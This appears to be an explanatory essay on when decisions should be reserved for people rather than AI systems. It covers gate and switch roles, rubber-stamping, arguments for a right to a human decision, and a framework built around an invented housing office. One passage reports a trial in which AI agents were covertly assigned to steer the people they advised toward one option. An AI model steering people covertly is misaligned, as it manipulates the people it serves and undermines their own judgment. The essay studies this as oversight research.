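# Keeping decisions human: choosing which ones to reserve, writing the rule, designing for it and checking that a person decides

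## What it means for a person to make a decision

A *human decision requirement* is a rule that a person, not an AI system, must make a certain decision. The rule may be in a statute, a company policy, or software that will not proceed until someone approves. The decision it covers is a *reserved decision*. The *reviewer* is the person who must make that decision or check a case on which an AI system has already produced an output. Anything the system offers the reviewer about the case, such as a score, a rank, a label or a draft letter, is a *recommendation*. Much data protection law regulates the opposite, the *solely automated decision*, in which no person is meaningfully involved.

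Such requirements appear in very different fields. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes software that ranks claims to humanitarian aid, with a rule that it may queue cases for a person but "may not reject anyone on its own". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior staff at the companies building the most capable AI models still authorise the most consequential steps, such as releasing a new model. The paper adds that it remains unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leave to people however capable their systems become.

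Under all these promises, a person can still sign every decision without deciding any of them. *Rubber-stamping* means approving AI outputs without forming one's own judgment on the case. Organisations had this problem long before they had AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who holds the information. A director who signs whatever the finance department puts on the desk has formal authority, but the finance department has most of the real authority.

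The running example is an invented housing office that receives 1,000 applications a week. An AI system recommends approval or refusal for each, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. A recommendation is wrong if a careful officer with the full file and the office's rules would decide the other way. Nobody in the office knows beforehand which 50 are wrong. The office has told applicants that a person decides every case.

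### Gates and switches

The office has promised what is commonly called a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the loop to early work on remotely operated machines. There, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to motors, forming a loop that can include a person. A housing decision has no such loop, because information arrives from many places and a letter goes out. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a human without making clear what that human does.

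Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the word "loop" but define the human roles by cause and effect. A person is a *gate* if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and a *switch* if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. On an influential scale of automation levels, the human is a gate at level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a switch at level 6, where the computer acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in the kind of role the human has, whereas the scale treats it as one more increment of machine authority. If the housing office's reviewer is off sick, applications wait when approval is required, but under a time-limited veto the decision letters go out without review.

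A reviewer who holds only a veto makes the decisions they change and supervises the rest. If the reviewer reads a file carefully and lets a refusal stand, then on Baum and Laux's account they have made no causal difference to that refusal, which would have gone out anyway. Baum and Laux do not consider the review useless, since the reviewer would have stopped a bad decision, and being ready to do so is much of good oversight. When the reviewer does step in, they become necessary to the particular outcome that results. If the office instead requires a sign-off before the letter is sent, even a refusal the reviewer leaves unchanged cannot go out without them, however routine the signature.

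Timing limits the switch further. A manager who reads on Friday a sample of the letters sent on Monday can change the system's settings for next week, but Monday's applicants already have their answers. Baum and Laux also count this as a switch, though a delayed one, and add a third form in which people set limits on the system in advance and revise them based on how it behaves. An intervention can make a person necessary to an individual decision only if it comes before the outcome takes effect.

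One process can also contain both arrangements. The rule in *AllotNet* requires a person to confirm each rejection but lets the machine rank cases. A housing office that copied this might issue approvals automatically and hold every refusal for a reviewer. It could then truthfully promise that a person confirms each refusal, but no longer that a person decides every case.

### Independent and machine-shaped judgment

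Baum and Laux add a second distinction about how the reviewer arrives at a view, which cause and effect leave open. Judgment is *independent* (they say "complementary") if the person could in principle have formed it by other means, so that the system adds information but doesn't change how the person reasons. Judgment is *machine-shaped* (they say "hybrid") if it could not have had the same content without the system's way of representing the case. Baum and Laux give an example of each combination of the two distinctions.

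| | Independent judgment | Machine-shaped judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | A judge weighs a reoffending risk score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, then passes sentence | A surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones |
| **Switch** | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots and steps in on the strength of their own assessment | A clinician overrides an intensive-care warning system after long use of it has reshaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger |

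The boundary is a matter of degree, and the judge's case is less clear than the table suggests. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the same situation in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* to explain anchoring: a judge who has seen a high risk score becomes more alert to facts in the file that fit it. The judge still reasons separately from the software, but the score has influenced which facts the judge reasons about.

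A person whose judgment is shaped by a machine can still make the decision, just as a surgeon guided by a display still performs the operation. The problem arises when a reviewer has to check the same system that shaped their view. The clinician in the last cell is influenced by the warning system's picture of danger even when overriding it. Baum and Laux call this position precarious because oversight presupposes some capacity to assess a case independently of the system. A housing reviewer who reads an AI-written summary instead of the file is in a similar position. If the summary omits a payslip that would have changed the answer, the reviewer can't discover it by rereading the summary.

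A reviewer may not notice that a system is influencing their judgment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may stay responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgment itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. Without a figure for how often people would have chosen it unaided, we cannot tell how much the agents influenced them. The design is still instructive because people made every choice themselves without being told that the advice favoured one option.

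### Why a gate can still be a rubber stamp

The definition of a gate does not require the person to think. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is still necessary to every outcome but oversees nothing. The click allows each outcome to happen but does not affect what that outcome is. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a gate of this kind.

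*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) introduces the term "quasi-automation" for the inclusion of humans as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated system. One of its three cases concerns police officers who search air passengers after an algorithm has scored them from booking records and social media data. The officers are formally allowed to ignore a lead, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow it, partly because the force uses each search to test whether the algorithm picks out the right people. Time is also short. The EU's border agency gave 12 seconds as the average time for a guard to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The claim that officers follow the leads rests partly on conversations with people who know the practice, so it is better evidence of how rubber-stamping can happen than of how often it does.

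The second case is content moderators at Facebook, who had a few seconds for each item and whose items were chosen by an algorithm. The third is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control. In Baum and Laux's terms this driver is a switch, but the driver takes over too slowly for an emergency, so quasi-automation can occur with switches as well as gates. Both the driver and the police officer are liable for an outcome they had little power to affect.

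Wagner offers seven signs by which to recognise quasi-automation:

- the person has little time for the task;
- the person has few qualifications for it;
- the person bears heavy liability if it goes wrong;
- the employer gives little support, psychological or otherwise;
- the person must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the person;
- the person cannot see all the relevant information;
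- the person lacks the authority to change the outcome, or hardly ever uses it.

The last sign is hard to interpret. Wagner holds that a reviewer with real agency should disagree with the machine regularly, but when a system is usually right, conscientious reviewers should agree with it most of the time, just as lazy ones would. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes this point about approvals that leave the output unchanged, which may reflect a strong model or a ceremonial review. Its term "fictional human oversight" instead describes arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical means to exercise independent judgment, whether time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. A reviewer who has all of these may still show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

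*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when human approval is only a formality, AI agents at banks and similar firms have more autonomy than the written policy states. Likewise, a housing office whose reviewers approve everything unread is running a solely automated process with an added delay, even if its website tells applicants otherwise. The law may or may not classify it that way.

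### Four conditions for a decision to be a person's own

The contrast between judging a case and processing it goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, and his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding, a computational activity that can be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgment and takes in non-mathematical things such as emotion. His "deciding" is therefore nearly the opposite of what a reserved decision requires. As Berry shows in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum drew on Hannah Arendt's remark that policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". Arendt was describing people. A clerk who adds up points and compares the total with a threshold is also calculating, so assigning a decision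 to a person does not by itself ensure that the person uses judgment.

What would? Four conditions together give a usable answer:

1. No outcome issues without the person.
2. The outcome would have been different if the person had read the case differently.
3. The person has the information and the authority to depart from the recommendation.
4. The person can give reasons for the outcome and answer for it.

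This list is a working synthesis, not a published standard or a legal test. The first condition is Baum and Laux's gate, and the second covers what that gate does not. The third combines several of Wagner's signs, and the fourth comes from philosophical accounts of responsibility.

The second condition is met when a different reading of the file would have led to a different letter, even with the same recommendation. For example, a system may recommend refusal because it has misread an applicant's income. If the reviewer finds the correct figure and the letter would still say no, the reviewer's reading had no effect on it. The condition doesn't require disagreement, so two reviewers who agree with every recommendation for a week may leave identical records even though one decided every case and the other decided none.

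If the reviewer's whole reading of a case comes from the system's own summary, the outcome depends on that reading, which in turn depends on the system. The third condition has to close this gap, so the information has to include something about the case besides the recommendation. The reviewer's authority also has to be real. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. A housing reviewer whose manager quietly reverses every override also has only a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still real, since a worker with a working stop button can halt a production line for no good reason, even though it would be foolish.

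A person who explains a refusal by saying "the system recommended it" identifies where the refusal came from but gives no reason that concerns the applicant. Answering for an outcome also depends on the earlier conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) starts from the view that responsibility requires both a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. In its experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings describe how participants felt, not how responsible they were, but they suggest that naming someone as accountable will not make that person experience the decision as theirs.

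The closest published set of conditions comes from Sterz and colleagues, who ask when human oversight is effective at reducing risk. Their overseer needs causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three amount to moral responsibility. A person can meet either their conditions or the four above without meeting the other set. Someone who watches a system attentively and can stop it may meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions but fail the first one above, because the system produces outcomes without them. Sterz and colleagues also describe a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person fails their test because the overseer's intentions don't fit the role. Under the four conditions above, the same person may well have made the decision,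 though an unjust one, which is a reason to hold them to account.

Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, as are most of the conditions listed here. How much of the file a reviewer must know depends on the case. A decision can also be made in a split second, and they count the worker who hits the stop button as a robot is about to injure someone. The first condition is the exception, since an outcome either waits for the person or does not.

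Another objection is that the four conditions concern the wrong person. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the judgment can still understand, question and reshape the decision, which sound judgment by the official does not settle. The objection is fair, and the conditions, which establish who decided, do not answer it. The reasons required by the fourth condition at least give a refused applicant something to dispute, but a separate rule has to provide the chance to dispute it.

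## Reasons for leaving a decision to a person, and the case against them

The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among the authorities that have endorsed a right to a human decision. The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out so that a person decides from the start, and a right that excludes machines from some kinds of decision altogether. The housing office could meet the first by hearing appeals, but the third would require a person for every case. The usual reasons for wanting a person to decide lead to quite different answers about which of these rights is worth having.

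### Cases that a general rule misses

Catherine Taylor, a woman from Arkansas, failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into the result. Huq (2020) takes this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He accepts that the story is compelling but argues that it does not justify a right to a human decision.

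A prediction system uses a fixed set of facts that are informative about most people. Some applicants have other circumstances that should change the decision, and a person who learns of them can take them into account. This matters most where people's situations vary widely and a mistake does serious harm. An appeal to a person is enough, because the applicant often knows what the system has missed. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a right to contest the blanket application of a rule learned from data, while computer scientists continue to improve how systems handle exceptions.

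Huq doubts that appeals would separate good claims from bad ones. Alongside the Catherine Taylors, he imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", who appeal even though the system correctly refused their claims. Money, education and social class may predict who will appeal more accurately than the merits of the claim do. Suppose the housing office wrongly refuses 30 people, and 10 of them appeal, along with 40 people it correctly refused. A reviewer can help at most 10 of the 30, and may give scarce homes to some of the 40. Huq adds that many benefit rules list all the facts that count, so a new fact outside the list can't change the result. And if the system lacks a fact that matters, the office should add it, which helps everyone in the same position.

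The last point is weaker than it looks. An office can't add a fact it doesn't know about, and appeals are one way it finds out. Huq himself accepts that individual review might help diagnose faults in a system. Catherine Taylor also couldn't wait for the next version of the software, because she needed somewhere to live. Huq's point about closed lists is strong for an income ceiling but much weaker for a standard such as "unsuitable as a tenant".

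In another kind of unusual case, the facts are complete and the rule is correctly applied, yet the result is intolerable. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* calls the capacity to recognise such a result a judge's conscience. Better data would not help, because the prediction contains no mistake. Huq responds to a related argument, about mercy, that mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. That is true, but a rule can ensure that somebody has the discretion to grant mercy without promising it to anyone.

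### Someone to answer for the outcome

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but a learning system can keep changing in use, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death. Since he finds that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself can fairly be blamed, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

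The argument applies to outcomes so serious that someone must be answerable for them, such as killing, imprisonment or the removal of a child from a family. If the outcome can't be undone, a person has to make the decision before it takes effect. For a refused housing application, an appeal to a person may be enough, since that person can answer for the final result.

The gap is arguably largely avoidable, because an organisation that knowingly uses an unpredictable system has chosen to run the risk, and a law could make the housing office pay for every wrongful refusal without any reviewer. But such a law would not ensure that anyone can explain why a particular applicant was refused, and adding a reviewer would not necessarily do so either. The police officers and drivers in Wagner's cases were liable for outcomes they had little power to affect. The responsibility argument therefore supports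 a human decision only where the person has enough time, information and authority to make it, since otherwise the person is just there to take the blame.

According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Requiring oversight is weaker than requiring a person to decide, because an officer who can only switch off a strike still provides oversight.

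In *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, the philosopher of technology Scott Robbins argues that machines should not make evaluative judgments. People can check whether a photograph shows a gun, but they can't check in the same way whether a traveller is "suspicious" or a candidate "good", because these are evaluations, and people's standards for them change. He considers it irresponsible to give a system a task if no one can establish that it does the task well. His argument rules out machine evaluations, however minor the case, but allows machines to establish facts even when the stakes are high.

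People's evaluations are no easier to verify, and officials often reach different ones. An office can also make an evaluation testable, for example by defining a "good tenant" as one who pays the rent for two years. But whoever wrote that definition has made the evaluation for every applicant at once and should answer for it. A reviewer who applies the definition adds little.

### Dignity and the chance to be heard

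Many people feel that a machine decision reduces them to a number. It is hard to base an argument on "dignity" because the word has too many meanings. Huq cites a survey that found five in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. A more exact version of the complaint is about being heard. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees respect in procedures that treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, conclude that automated adjudication is an oxymoron to the extent that machines can't respond to reasons.

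On this argument, a human decision-maker should hear people before judging their conduct or rejecting their claims. An appeal is second best because the applicant has to argue against a refusal already made. A hearing adds little when the decision depends on a measurement, such as whether a form arrived by the deadline.

Huq questions whether a human decision-maker treats people with more respect than a machine would. In a crowded welfare office, a stranger may spend a few minutes examining a claimant's failings while others listen, and may dislike the claimant. He suggests a machine could spare people this, and points to users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. He also notes that the right to a lawyer protects a defendant's choice of who speaks for them more than any interest in taking part personally. The present generation may want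 a human listener out of habit, and its children may not.

The first of these points does not defeat the argument, because humiliating hearings are a reason to hold better hearings. A more serious difficulty has grown since Fuller and Waldron wrote, because current AI systems can read an applicant's letter and answer the arguments in it. Defenders can therefore no longer rely on a machine's inability to take in reasons. They are left with the belief that being heard means being heard by another person. Researchers can measure whether the public shares that belief.

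### Do people find human decisions fairer?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,710 people each read one story in which a man was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was reached. All of them described the decision-maker as highly competent. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on average. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, and the gap was 0.58 points.

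In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and a traceable decision raised it by 0.30. Neither increase differed discernibly between human and machine judges. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This finding is useful to a government that could afford hearings only if machines held them. But the comparison is unequal, and a human judge who also held a hearing and explained the decision would still be rated fairer than the algorithm.

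The researchers then estimated how much of the gap each factor explained. Readers' beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29%, their beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the judge's understanding of Smith's perspective for 12%, and Smith's opportunity to voice his arguments for only 2%. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call the assumptions behind these estimates strong, and they cannot verify them. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges comes from a belief that they do the job better, and that preference could fade as people see machines do well.

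In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather be judged by. Each person made eight such choices, and the systems' features varied independently. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that someone chose a system.

| Feature of the hiring system | Change in probability of being chosen, in percentage points |
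|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, compared with AI alone | +29 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, compared with AI alone | +26 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +29 |
| Human review after a rejection | +16 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +13 |
| Meaningful explanation | +13 |
| Independent bias audit | +7 |

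Wang and colleagues found that respondents valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value them more when mistakes are common. The result therefore fits the view that people value the procedure partly for itself, though respondents may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. Human involvement kept a large advantage even at the lowest error rate, which suggests that accuracy alone would not close the gap. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents did not have to spend time or effort on appeals.

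The second row of the table shows that people liked having AI screen applicants first almost as much as having a human decide every case, even though no human sees the applicants the AI rejects. Research on courts points the same way. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate rulings in sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. The decision-maker was either a person working alone, an algorithm, or a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on the research, describes how the study also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief. Human review removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions even when the judge gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny, and the researchers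 warn of "human-washing". Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated human and AI judges working together much like human judges.

A public body could therefore gain most of the perceived fairness of a human decision by having someone glance at each file. These experiments are good evidence that people want a person involved, but they give an organisation no reason to have that person actually decide, so the case for that must rest on other reasons.

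### Judgment by someone who could stand in one's place

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson looked for a reason to leave judgment to people that would still hold if machines stopped making their present mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who pass judgment should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be the defendant, with the neighbour on the jury. Because they could change places, they judge each other as equals. An AI system can't be imprisoned or evicted, so it can't change places with the people it judges, however good its verdicts are.

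The argument fits criminal guilt and punishment best, and extends to other decisions in which public officials judge a person, such as whether to remove a child from a parent's care. It has little bearing on decisions such as whether to refund a camera. Where it applies, a person must decide from the start, because on this view even the first judgment has to come from an equal.

In practice the roles seldom reverse. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and many officials decide about people whose lives are nothing like their own. A machine can also apply one rule to everybody, including the minister who ordered it and the engineers who built it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the reversal only has to be possible in principle, because their argument concerns equal standing, not sympathy or likely experience. An official who refuses a housing application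 could, for example, lose their job and apply to the same office next year. This answer will satisfy people who already think that equal standing matters apart from results, but those who care only about how many applicants get the right decision have no reason to accept it.

### Choices between values with no common measure

Some choices have no right answer for a machine to predict. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of someone choosing between careers as an accountant and as a musician. Accounting offers more financial security and music more artistic pleasure, and neither career seems better overall. They don't seem equal either, because then an extra $500 a year for the accountant should settle the choice, and it often doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski builds on, calls such options "on a par". Kozlovski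 argues that a person has to resolve the choice by committing to one kind of life, and in doing so gives themselves a new reason to live that way. A program could easily pick a career, but a person who let it do so would give up the power to shape who they are.

Kozlovski rejects two simpler ways of sorting decisions. One is by whether the stakes are high, but people already let machines trade stocks and drive cars. The other is by whether the decision is personal, but societies face hard choices too. For example, a health service may have to decide whether scarce treatment goes to the worst-off patients or to those who would benefit most. Decisions like these need a person at the start because an appeal can't correct a choice that had no correct answer.

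The $500 test is less conclusive than it seems. A person may be unsure how much security and pleasure matter to them, and a small raise would not remove that uncertainty even if one career were better. Better information might therefore settle some choices that seem hard. But uncertainty does not explain well why people who know all the facts still disagree about which patients should come first.

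In a public body, personal commitments also lead to similar people being treated differently, as when one housing officer commits to putting families first and a colleague commits to putting disabled applicants first. The institution should instead make the commitment openly and apply it to everyone. Kozlovski's argument then supports having people choose the priority rule, which a machine may be able to apply to most of the 1,000 applications. It supports having a person decide individual cases only where no rule could reasonably settle the priorities in advance.

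### Democratic legitimacy and the check on power

Public authority is supposed to come from the people it governs. Voters choose representatives, who make laws and appoint officials, and each has to justify their actions to someone else. An AI system that decided how much weight to give disability relative to overcrowding would be making public policy outside this chain. The argument applies to public decisions that set priorities or involve discretion, and has little bearing on a private firm's choice of supplier.

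Huq points out that the state does a great deal without hearing from individuals or giving them reasons. Legislatures change people's rights by statute, and the US Supreme Court declines most appeals without explanation. He also argues that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose what to predict and which data to use. A parliament can authorise an algorithm much as it authorises a tax table. He admits he has no complete reply to the claim that the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation, and says only that he does not find it compelling.

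The tax table is a good comparison when the legislature has decided what goes in it. If the legislature has written only "priority need", the software supplier may decide what that means, which can involve many of the normative choices that Huq himself describes in system design. Democratic legitimacy requires accountable people to make those choices, but it requires a person to review each letter only if the law has deliberately left individual cases to an official's discretion.

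The check on power works differently because it depends on how many people are involved. A mayor who wants to evict every tenant of one nationality needs officers to prepare the notices and bailiffs to carry them out. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If software prepares the notices and machines enforce them, the mayor needs almost nobody. Huq makes part of this argument when he observes that automation makes each use of state power cheaper. He accepts that there might be an obligation to keep humans involved in drone strikes if their presence restrained the use of lethal force without seriously harming the war effort. The argument applies to coercive powers such as force, detention, eviction and surveillance. It supports requiring approval before the action from several people who don't all depend on the same superior.

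Delay can obstruct good policies as well as bad ones, and officials have often carried out unjust orders without protest. Their discretion has also allowed them to discriminate. This history makes the check less valuable, but a safeguard that works only occasionally may still be worth these drawbacks if the abuse it prevents is grave enough. That is a reason to confine it to the most dangerous powers.

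Huq's main objection is that scattered individuals can't restrain a powerful state by exercising rights one at a time. He cites half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice, during which the state found other ways to exert pressure. This is persuasive against a right that each tenant has to claim, but a rule that three officers must approve every eviction works without any action by the tenant. Huq argues only against an individual right. He accepts that human decisions can be a useful, though not essential, part of an institution's design, and many reserved decisions are of this kind.

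### A right to a better machine decision

Huq's alternative depends on accuracy. He argues that the law doesn't promise anyone a correct result. Even the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt accepts some wrongful convictions. On this view, the important question for Catherine Taylor is whether the system that judged her was flawed, which can't be determined from her case alone. Where machines and people can both do a task, he finds that machines often make fewer mistakes and that human reviewers may add new ones. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences nearly doubled in some jurisdictions. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to having people choose where to look,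 and they found far fewer.

Huq also answers the objection that using statistics fails to treat people as individuals. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend in front of it can see that it is. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend's belief would have changed. Huq accepts that this difference may matter when the state blames someone for a past act, because punishment deters only if it depends on what people actually did. It matters less for predictions, and most government systems make predictions. The housing office could use statistics to estimate whether an applicant will keep up with the rent, but it would need evidence about that applicant to find that they had lied on the form. Even then, a machine could have that evidence, and a human might rely on generalisations.

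Huq tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* instead of a right to a human one. The system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality to later work. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses the analysis in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. He adds that people already like some automated procedures. Customers who used eBay's automated dispute system were more inclined to come back than customers who had never had a dispute. Some claimants now wait years for a human official to decide, and Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions instead.

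Unlike an eBay customer, though, an applicant for public housing usually can't go elsewhere. The right Huq proposes is also hard for an individual to use. To show that training data are flawed, an applicant needs access to the system and the expertise to test it, while an applicant appealing to a person may only need to supply a missing payslip. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an independent audit less than half as much as an appeal. Testing is still necessary, but a housing office can test its system and also hear appeals. Huq's best argument against doing both is that money spent on appeals can't be spent on improving the system.

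Huq and Coglianese both make an exception for value judgments. Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and Coglianese excludes fundamental value choices. But Huq presents this as a technical limit. He expected another such limit, the difficulty of inferring causes, to disappear in perhaps less than a decade. AI systems now write reasoned answers to ethical questions. If people come to judge those answers good, Huq's exception will need a moral defence of the kind that Kozlovski or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer.

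In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) examines the aims behind the European right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and similarly concludes that it has failed on all counts. He proposes supporting human agency by other legal means, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop" and better ways to frame and contest automated decisions. In the housing office, tenants might help to set the priorities beforehand, refused applicants might challenge the result afterwards, and an independent body might supervise the whole system. The right's failure in practice does not refute the reasons for having it, but a legislator who accepts those reasons can't assume that adding a human reviewer will achieve the right's aims.

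### If the machine is more accurate

Suppose housing officers working alone would get 80 of the 1,000 weekly applications wrong, compared with the system's 50. The argument from missed facts is then much weaker, provided that the system is also better for unusual applicants. A system that is better on average can still be much worse for one group, and those people would still need an appeal. The argument from conscience still applies, because it concerns cases in which following the office's rules gives an intolerable result, and accuracy here means agreement with those rules.

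The wish to be heard is still a reason to leave a decision to a person, but a weaker one. If people prefer human judges partly because they think them more accurate and thorough, evidence to the contrary should weaken that preference. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of it would remain. A defender would still need to explain why a hearing before a person is worth 30 more wrong letters a week, which is difficult for routine housing claims. Responsibility still requires that someone be answerable, but that can often be the person who chose and tested the system. A person needs to review the individual case when the outcome is grave, as with a killing or a prison sentence, and a general answer about the system's record would not be enough.

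Greater machine accuracy doesn't weaken the argument from role-reversibility, which never depended on results, or Kozlovski's argument, which concerns decisions that have no correct answer. The argument from democratic legitimacy also still holds, though for most public services it requires only that people choose the rules, which either people or machines could then apply. The check on power becomes more important as machines improve, because a system that carries out every instruction without error would do so even for a mayor with unlawful aims, whom reluctant officials might have refused to help.

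## Choosing which decisions to reserve

Some reasons for a human decision apply only to outcomes as grave as imprisonment, some apply only where no correct answer exists, and several can be met by allowing an appeal. An organisation therefore has to list the decisions in each process and examine each one separately. The housing office's list would include checking that a form is complete, comparing an income with the legal ceiling, judging whether someone is "unsuitable as a tenant", ranking the people who qualify by priority, and evicting a tenant who has stopped paying.

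One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines from 2017, is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked researchers what this would mean. The psychologist Joshua Greene wondered what could count as breaking the principle, since people build every AI system and so, in some sense, delegate whatever it does. He answered that people should have decided which decisions the machines make. An office that buys software to sort its post, and later finds that the software has been rejecting late applications, has not decided to delegate those rejections.

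### Six questions and four results

No published standard contains exactly this list, but six questions are enough to sort most decisions:

1. Is there an agreed standard of correctness, so that careful officers with the same file would reach the same answer?
2. Can the office undo the outcome, and how much harm will the person suffer before it does?
3. Does the law give the official discretion, or does it fix the result once the facts are known?
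4. Who will explain the outcome, answer for it and correct it?
5. Is a competent person available before the decision has to take effect?
6. How many cases are there?

The answers lead to one of four results: a person decides without AI, a person decides with AI advice, AI decides but a person hears appeals, or AI decides alone.

Staffing and caseload come last because savings should not make up for a failure on the other questions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a similar order for judging AI systems in general, first excluding any use that breaches minimum rights and then comparing the remaining options on performance and other criteria. The study is conceptual and reports no trial, but its reasoning is sound, because if an office added everything into a single score, a large enough saving could outweigh a family's right to a hearing.

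If the law leaves a decision to an official's discretion, or there is no agreed standard for making it, a person should decide. That person should have AI advice only if someone can check it. An officer considering an eviction can compare an AI system's total of unpaid rent with the bank records. Nobody can check a "suitability" score like that, so the officer should judge suitability without one. An institution can sometimes create the missing standard itself. For example, a council can fix the order of priority, so that all that remains is to apply it.

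Where a standard exists and the law leaves no choice, who decides depends on whether the office can undo the outcome. If it can't, a person decides before the outcome takes effect, with AI advice if the advice improves the decisions. Otherwise, AI decides and the applicant may appeal to a person. AI decides alone only when a mistake does so little harm that an appeal would be more trouble than the mistake. In every case the office must be able to name an official who knows how the system performs and has the power to correct its decisions, and it should not let AI decide until it can.

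| Decision in the housing office | Answers that settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the order of priority among groups of applicants | No agreed standard; the law leaves the choice to the council | A person decides without AI |
| Refusing someone as "unsuitable as a tenant" | The law gives discretion; nobody can check a suitability score | A person decides without AI |
| Evicting a tenant for unpaid rent | An officer can check the arrears; the tenant may never get the home back | A person decides with AI advice |
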